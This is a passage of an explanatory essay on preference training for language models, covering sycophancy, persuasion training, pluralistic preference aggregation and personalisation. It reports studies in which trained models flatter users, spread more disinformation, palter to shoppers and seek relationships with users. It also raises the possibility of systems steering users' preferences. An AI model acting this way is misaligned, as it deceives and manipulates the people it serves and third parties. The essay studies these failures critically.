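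A few very attractive answers can change the result. Suppose all correcting answers score 0, while nine in ten agreeing answers score −0.5 and the tenth scores 2. Agreeing answers have a lower average reward, and light training (β = 4) reduces their share slightly, from 30% to 29%. But stronger training raises their share to 36% at β = 1 and 71% at β = 0.5. A developer who tested only β = 4 would think training had made the model more honest.

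The rewards come from raters' choices between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. Whether agreement is rewarded more overall depends on the average of log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of raters who choose agreement on each pair. If raters choose agreement 60% of the time on nine pairs but only 1% of the time on a tenth, the average is slightly negative, so correction is rewarded more overall. A strong dislike of the worst flattery can therefore outweigh a mild preference for agreement elsewhere.

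To see how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues collected 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of many factual questions and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest. So preference training would have discouraged flattery on most of these questions. However, the researchers had told a model to write the agreeing and correcting answers, and ordinary answers might score differently.

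They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief. In the example where every agreeing answer scores 0.5 higher, a penalty of 0.5 would keep agreement at 30%. They prove that their penalty changes the trained policy as little as possible while preventing an increase in agreement, but they didn't train a model with it. An earlier study found that penalising agreement when choosing the best of several answers reduced sycophancy.

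The penalty needs a program that recognises agreement. Agreement can be hard to recognise when a reply only hints at it, and training may produce agreement that the program misses. The developer must also know that the user's belief is false, which is easy for a date in history but much harder for a quarrel between friends. Keeping agreement at its original level also doesn't remove the flattery that was already there.

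Choosing different raters might help too. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that people who judge answers to their own questions favour agreement more than independent raters do, because they may share the mistaken belief behind the question. If they are right, that would be a reason to give thumbs-up ratings less weight than independent comparisons, especially after the flattering GPT-4o update.

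### Sales, votes and persuasion

Flattering advice about a quarrel also affects the other person in it, who gives the model no feedback. The conflict is sharper when a company trains a model to win sales or votes, because a misleading message can produce the result the company wants.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, to write sales messages, campaign statements and social media posts. The audience was GPT-4o-mini playing 20 different people. For each product, candidate or news story, the audience compared two messages and commented on them. The models learned to imitate the message the majority preferred and, in one version of the training, also to predict the comments. This is a simpler use of preferences than RLHF, but the pressure to please the audience is similar.

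The table shows how often GPT-4o found a fault in the messages before and after training that included the comments.

| Share of messages with the fault | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading claims about a product | 0.9%, 1.3% | 2.3%, 2.6% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7%, 7.2% | 5.1%, 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7%, 29.9% | 23.0%, 25.0% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7%, 4.8% | 7.8%, 5.5% |
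| Posts encouraging harmful behaviour | 1.6%, 1.9% | 1.0%, 1.4% |

The share of Qwen's social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, which the paper's abstract reports as a 188.6% increase. On 1,024 test stories, that means about 49 faulty posts instead of 17, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Llama's disinformation fell on the same task, from about 80 posts to 57. Qwen made misleading product claims in only four more messages than before, and its sales messages beat the untrained model's in just 50.5% of contests. It is worrying that most of the figures rose even though the models were instructed to be truthful, but several of the individual increases could be noise.

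El and Zou checked one result with human buyers. When people chose between descriptions Llama wrote before and after training, they picked the trained model's 520 times out of 925, or 56.2%. This shows that what the model learned from a simulated audience also worked on people. But most of the descriptions contained no false claims, so the result doesn't show that buyers fell for any.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, provides stronger evidence from human audiences. In the study, nearly 77,000 people in the United Kingdom talked with one of 19 models about political issues. Training the models for persuasion made them up to 51% more persuasive. The methods that increased persuasion also tended to make the models' claims less accurate.

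A developer could add a reward for accuracy by having a judge compare every claim with the product description. That would catch an invented feature, but a message can mislead without stating anything false. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) calls this paltering. For example, an assistant might praise a phone's camera to a customer who needs long battery life, without mentioning that the battery is poor. The paper measured how often people made poor purchases after talking to a shopping assistant, and found that paltering did more harm after RLHF than before it, while vague "weasel words" did less.

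The buyer can judge such advice better after using the product. *RLHS* (2025) approximates this by showing evaluators the simulated consequences of the advice before they judge it. In a user study, people reached their goals more often with a model trained this way than with one trained by ordinary RLHF. The method depends on the simulation revealing the fault, and a model with no information about the poor battery can't simulate the buyer's disappointment.

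A shop could wait for the real outcome and ask customers about their purchases a month later. This would delay the feedback, and some customers would blame the advice for a faulty product or a late delivery. Waiting also wouldn't solve the problem for campaign messages, which may harm voters who never saw them.

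## Whose preferences are learned, and whether preferences are the right target

Comparisons don't record the harm a message does to people who never saw it. Raters can also lose out when they want different things, because a reward model gives each answer a single score, so training has to combine their choices into one ranking.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose 100 students compare reply A, which leaves out the grant, with reply B, which explains it. For 60 of them, A is slightly better, worth 1 more than B. For the other 40, who may need the grant to afford college, A is worth 5 less. A wins 60% of comparisons, but its average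 value compared with B is

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−5) = −1.4.

If reply A wins 60% of comparisons with reply B, the Bradley–Terry model gives A a reward 0.41 higher than B's. Suppose the untuned model writes the two replies equally often. The best policy then writes A 60% of the time when the KL penalty's weight, β, is 1, and 98% of the time when β is 0.1. With a weak KL penalty, a modest majority can therefore determine nearly every reply.

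Asking more students wouldn't help. If the 40 lost only 1 each, A's average value would be +0.2, yet everyone would make the same choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons alone. Comparisons give the right order when people's values vary around every answer's average in the same way, as they might with ordinary differences in taste, but they can fail when one answer badly hurts a particular group.

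### Training as a Borda count

The students' income affects their choices but is not an input to the reward model. Siththaranjan and colleagues call such information hidden context. They show that when it is present, standard training ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule equivalent to ranking each answer by its average win rate against the others. This happens because training adjusts the scores until each answer's predicted average win rate matches its actual one, and a higher score always means a higher predicted rate. The proof assumes that raters compare every pair equally often and that the model can give any answer any score.

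Suppose the chatbot can also write reply C, which discusses the grant at length, while B covers it in two sentences. The 60 better-off students prefer A to B and B to C. The other 40 prefer B to C and C to A.

| Reply | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, no mention of the grant | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B, short mention | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
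| C, long discussion | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B now gets the highest score, although students still prefer A to B by 60 to 40. This is a good argument for the Borda count, because B is everyone's first or second choice while A is the last choice of 40 students. But B wins only because the options included C, which is nobody's favourite. The ranking of A and B therefore depends on what else the model happens to write.

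The rule also rewards dishonesty. If the 60 students claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win with 60%. Paid raters may have little reason to do this, but an organised group of users might.

A Borda count usually gives less weight to extreme preferences than an average of values does. Whether this is fair depends on the case. It hurts the students who need the grant, but it also limits the influence of a few people with dangerous or exaggerated demands. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge both effects. Averaging also requires a common scale on which one person's loss of 5 outweighs five other people's gains of slightly less than 1, and comparisons don't provide that scale.

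### Who the raters are

The result also depends on who compares the answers, and InstructGPT learned from about 40 contractors. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including British and American samples of 300 each, matched to the national census by age, sex and ethnicity. Participants first described themselves and how they wanted a model to behave. Each then had about six conversations with chatbots, some on any subject and others on their values or a controversial topic. In each conversation, they scored the opening answers from up to four of 21 models, then continued with the one they liked best.

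Most participants agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful, rating the importance of these qualities at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. They were split on whether it should reflect their own values, with widely spread scores that averaged 54. The sample leaned towards white, Western and educated people, and all participants spoke English. Participants also wrote their own prompts, so a difference between two countries' scores may come from different questions as much as from different tastes.

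In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), most of them at Meta, gave the same prompts to 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They ran the survey through the polling company YouGov. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as for travel advice or help with writing, and chose among four answers. For most requests, two answers reflected opposite values and a third was balanced. The fourth was an ordinary answer from a Llama model.

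The values came from two scales used in international surveys. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from economic and physical security to individual self-expression. In every country, the average person was near the middle of both scales, but many people fell into each of the four combinations. The 21 models tested almost always gave secular, self-expressive answers in English, and the range of their answers included only 41% of people's preference scores.

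The other 59% were not necessarily displeased with the models. The main analysis leaves out every case where someone chose the ordinary Llama answer, which could make models look less representative than they are. People may also have picked a religious answer because it was warmer. The evidence that people within a country differ is stronger than the evidence for the exact figure.

### Disagreements that comparisons never reveal

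If a grieving user is offered four secular replies, their choice shows which of those they like best, but not whether their values would lead them to prefer a religious one. Zhang and colleagues found that when a model wrote four answers independently, on average only 15% of the sets included a traditional answer and 30% included one that emphasised security. When they asked the model to write four answers together that represented "diverse values", these figures rose to 60% and 53%.

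They then trained models towards each end of the two scales, using an AI judge to choose the preferred answers. Models trained on ordinary answers, even answers from 21 different models, beat their starting versions only about half the time. Those trained on the deliberately varied answers from a single model won about 70–90% of comparisons. Because the same judge chose the training answers and scored the results, these figures show that varied answers make values easier to learn, but not that people would like the resulting models.

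The researchers used this method to collect a public dataset, Community Alignment, from the same five countries. The table compares it with PRISM.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per person | 19 | 67 |
| People judging each prompt | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

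When ten people judge the same answers, researchers can tell a disputed answer from a bad one. People also explained their choice in 44% of comparisons. They earned $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their country and education, so this kind of data is expensive.

Forcing people to choose one answer can also hide agreement. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to mark each of three answers to a prompt as acceptable or not, with three people judging each of 107 prompts. On 79% of the prompts, at least two of the three people accepted two or more of the same answers, so keeping only the top answer would have discarded at least one other that most of them accepted. For one prompt about using Malay in a private company, all three people accepted practical advice, and two also accepted an answer about language and national identity.

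The 79% figure doesn't show that several answers reflect shared points of view. Participants accepted 65% of all answers, and independent random judgments at that rate would still have given about 80% of prompts two or more answers with majority support. The participants' written reasons are better evidence of shared views. Chua and colleagues also assigned people to prompts at random, so a majority means two individuals, and the study can't show whether different ethnic or regional groups accepted the same answers.

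They also did not train a model. A reward model would give two equally popular answers similar scores, and training with a KL penalty could keep both. But when one answer is slightly more popular, training with a weak penalty can make the model give it almost every time, as happened with the reply that left out the grant. A developer who asked people which answers are acceptable, as well as which is best, would at least know when a close second is worth keeping.

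### Scores that allow for disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of values for each answer. In one version, it outputs an average μ and a standard deviation s, which training fits using

P(A beats B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. A large s suggests that something the model can't see affects how people judge the answer. The developer can then reward answers by the low end of their range, so that a policy avoids those that some people strongly dislike.

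The researchers tested this on a dataset in which raters had picked the more helpful answer in half the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The reward model's training data didn't show which criterion applied. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time. Scoring answers by the bottom 1% of the predicted range reduced this to 13% in one version and 20% in another. Accuracy at predicting the more helpful answer on ordinary prompts fell from 68% to 66%. These tests scored existing answers, and the hidden context was a difference in instructions, so they don't show how well the method protects a minority of users.

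Such caution can also block very good answers. If an answer is worth 10 to 98 people and −1 to the other two, the worst-off 1% get −1, so the method ranks it below an answer worth 0 to everyone. The method also still learns from comparisons, so it can't reliably distinguish a large loss from a small one.

### Protecting a group, or giving it a separate model

A developer who knows which group each rater belongs to can train a reward model for each group and then improve the result for whichever group does worst. MaxMin-RLHF, a 2024 method by Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues, takes this approach. In the grant example, the worst-off group gets −5 from reply A and 0 from reply B, so the method selects B, even though each of the other 60 students gets 1 less from B than from A.

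This requires comparing scores across groups, but Bradley–Terry rewards have no natural zero. Their size also depends on how consistently people choose, so a group of hurried raters would get small reward gaps even if the answers mattered a great deal to them. The developer also has to decide which groups to recognise. If every small group counts, one of them could block an answer that helps everyone else.

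There can still be good reasons to give some people more say. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted stories. Most would say yes, but their answers would leave out the claims of copyright holders, so the developer might give those holders a veto. When raters judge harm, Tan and colleagues suggest favouring those the harm would affect most, who also tend to know more about it.

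Training a separate model for each group avoids forcing a compromise on everyone, but each model needs its own data. At the earlier rate of a dollar per comparison, 5,000 comparisons for each of five communities would cost $25,000. Having three specialists judge every pair for each of five professions would cost nearly $1.9 million. Each model would also need its own tests and updates.

A separate model may still serve many members of its community badly. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of young Malaysians in which 49% supported special privileges for Malays and indigenous groups and 48% supported equal treatment for all. In that survey, 73% of Malay respondents supported the privileges, so a model that assumed this view would be wrong about more than a quarter of them. Professions are probably a better basis for separate models, because their members share a task and many standards.

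### A model for each person

Personalisation takes this division down to the individual user. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested it on 530 of the original PRISM participants, from 52 countries, two years after they had given their ratings. The researchers used those ratings to train a small Llama model with a version of DPO that learns something about each user.

The method puts ten learned vectors, which work like invisible words, before each prompt. It builds every user's vectors by mixing the same shared components in different proportions, so people with similar tastes can benefit from one another's data. Training combines two losses:

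loss = α × (DPO loss with the user's vectors) + (1 − α) × (DPO loss with generic vectors).

The number α sets how much weight the individual gets. A new user, about whom the model knows nothing, gets the generic vectors.

Each participant talked to four models without knowing which was which: the personalised model, a model trained with ordinary DPO on everyone's ratings, the original Llama model, and a Llama model whose instructions described the user.

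| Model | Chosen after first answer | Rating after conversation, compared with original | Length of first answer, in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised DPO | 31.8% | +5.8 | 355 |
| DPO on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 | 355 |
| Original | 22.0% | – | 306 |
| Description of the user | 17.7% | −3.6 | 262 |

Most of the benefit came from training on a varied group of people, and learning individual tastes added only about 1.5 points to ratings out of 100. Length explains part of the results, since every extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of an answer being chosen by about 1.6. After a correction for length, the personalised model kept some of its lead over the original, and the description's disadvantage became much smaller. The description might therefore do better with a model that wrote longer answers.

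The gain may be small because PRISM has so little data on each person. The experiment tested only people whose ratings were already in the training data, so it doesn't show how many comparisons a new user would need. For a rough estimate for one trait, suppose half of users prefer brief answers and half prefer detailed ones, and each picks the kind they prefer 75% of the time. If someone chooses the brief answer in seven of ten comparisons, the odds are 81 to 1 that they prefer brief answers. But if people follow their preference only 55% of the time, choosing the brief answer in 55 of 100 comparisons gives odds of about 7 to 1. So ten comparisons might reveal a strong preference, while a weak one could take hundreds, and each person has many preferences.

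A developer can't easily avoid this work by simulating users. When GPT-4o was given each participant's profile and played that person, it picked the participant's favourite model 32% of the time after holding its own conversations, and 40% after reading the participant's real ones. Random guessing would give 25%. The participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on the favourite 69% of the time.

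Personal models could also reinforce what users already believe. On scales from 1 to 10, an AI judge scored the two DPO models 0.5 higher than the other two for sycophancy and 0.6 higher for seeking a relationship with the user. Participants rated answers with these traits more highly, even after ratings were corrected for length. This analysis grouped the two DPO models together, so the experiment doesn't show that personalisation made sycophancy worse than ordinary DPO did. There is still good reason to worry, because a model that relies heavily on one user's choices loses much of the correction that other people's comparisons may provide.

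A personal model also assumes that the user has stable preferences to learn, which Ghafouri and colleagues recommend checking first. PRISM-X offers fairly encouraging evidence of stability, since 92% of participants agreed that what they had written in 2023 about how a model should behave still reflected their preferences. However, people may be inclined to agree with their own words, and 47% edited them when given the chance. Participants were also much more comfortable with models that learn from ratings or stated wishes than with models that infer preferences from personal data, which is a reason to let users see and change what a model has learned.

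### What a choice leaves out

All these remedies try to learn people's preferences more accurately, but Tan and colleagues argue that even perfectly recorded preferences would be the wrong target for a general assistant.

Tan and colleagues' objection starts with the fact that a preference shows only that one option ranks above another. Suppose two teachers prefer the same explanation of fractions, one because it is short and the other because it uses a diagram. They would disagree about a long explanation with a diagram, so a model needs information about their reasons to predict what they would want in a new situation. More comparisons could help separate length from diagrams, but Tan and colleagues argue that ideas such as helpfulness are too complex to treat as simple features of an answer. Judging whether an explanation helps, for instance, requires working out what the pupil is trying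 to do.

They also argue that some values don't fit on one scale. Their example is a person choosing between a democratic country where they risk severe poverty and a secure life in a country without political freedom. The person may consider neither option better, but also not consider them equally good. If the options were equal, adding $100 to one should decide the choice, but it probably wouldn't. A single reward can't represent this, because its scores either rank one option higher or make them equal. A developer could keep separate scores for separate values, but would still need a rule for what to do when they conflict.

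Preferences also change, sometimes because of the model. A system built to satisfy its users could do so by steering them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. People who have few opportunities may learn to want less, and it isn't clear that a model should be trained to satisfy those reduced preferences.

Tan and colleagues argue instead that a model should meet the standards of its role, and that everyone with a stake in that role should help decide those standards. They point out that preference training often does something like this already. InstructGPT's raters judged whether answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, rather than which answers they would want for themselves, so on this view their comparisons are evidence about a standard.

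This objection is weaker for narrow tasks. Tan and colleagues accept that a single reward can be reasonable for shopping, planning a trip or solving maths homework, where people are usually willing to trade one value against another. The same is mostly true of the shop's replies to complaints.

### A tutor and a clinician's assistant

Even when the subject is simple, a model's role affects how far it should follow a user's preferences. A pupil stuck on an equation, for example, may prefer the reply that solves it, but a good tutor would more often find the mistake, give a hint and let the pupil finish, because the aim is for the pupil to solve the next equation alone. The pupil's choices are still useful for learning which examples make sense and whether the tone is discouraging. But they are poor evidence about how much help to give, and a personal model trained on them could learn to do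 the pupil's homework instead of teaching.

A clinician using an assistant is an expert, but the assistant's answers also affect the patient. A busy doctor may like short summaries that support the diagnosis she already favors, but the role requires the assistant to mention a dangerous drug interaction even when that makes the summary longer, and to point out a test result that doesn't fit the diagnosis. If the patient has to choose between a treatment that may extend life and one that causes less pain, the assistant should explain both options. Tan and colleagues hold that a good assistant should help people make such choices without pretending to know which option is better.

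Someone still has to write these standards down, for example as a rubric, and people will disagree about them. Teachers differ over how long a pupil should struggle, and patients may want more say than a medical body would give them.

### Preferences as evidence

That disagreement supports the case for keeping preferences. "Give enough help, but not too much" is a sensible standard, but it leaves open whether the third hint should reveal the next step. A practical way to decide is to ask experienced teachers to compare hints, and their choices are preferences too. Comparisons can also show when a standard serves the profession better than the people it is meant to help. A developer who dismissed pupils' choices whenever they conflicted with the teachers' would miss that the hints were confusing.

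The two sides disagree less than their language suggests, since Tan and colleagues accept preferences as data. They mainly disagree about what should happen when people consistently prefer something that a role's standards rule out.

A developer who treats preferences as the goal would try to measure them better. For a tutoring model, that means recruiting a wider range of pupils, showing them substantially different answers, recording who chose what and reporting results for each group. If most pupils still preferred full solutions after seeing their exam results, the developer would have the model give full solutions.

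A developer who follows Tan and colleagues would first agree on the tutor's job with teachers, pupils and parents. Raters would then judge each reply against that job and give their reasons. Some requirements, such as not doing assessed work for the pupil, would stay fixed however many people voted against them. Finally, the developer would test whether pupils could solve new problems without the tutor. If they could but hated using it, the developer would use their comparisons to change its tone, pace and examples, but not the fixed requirements.
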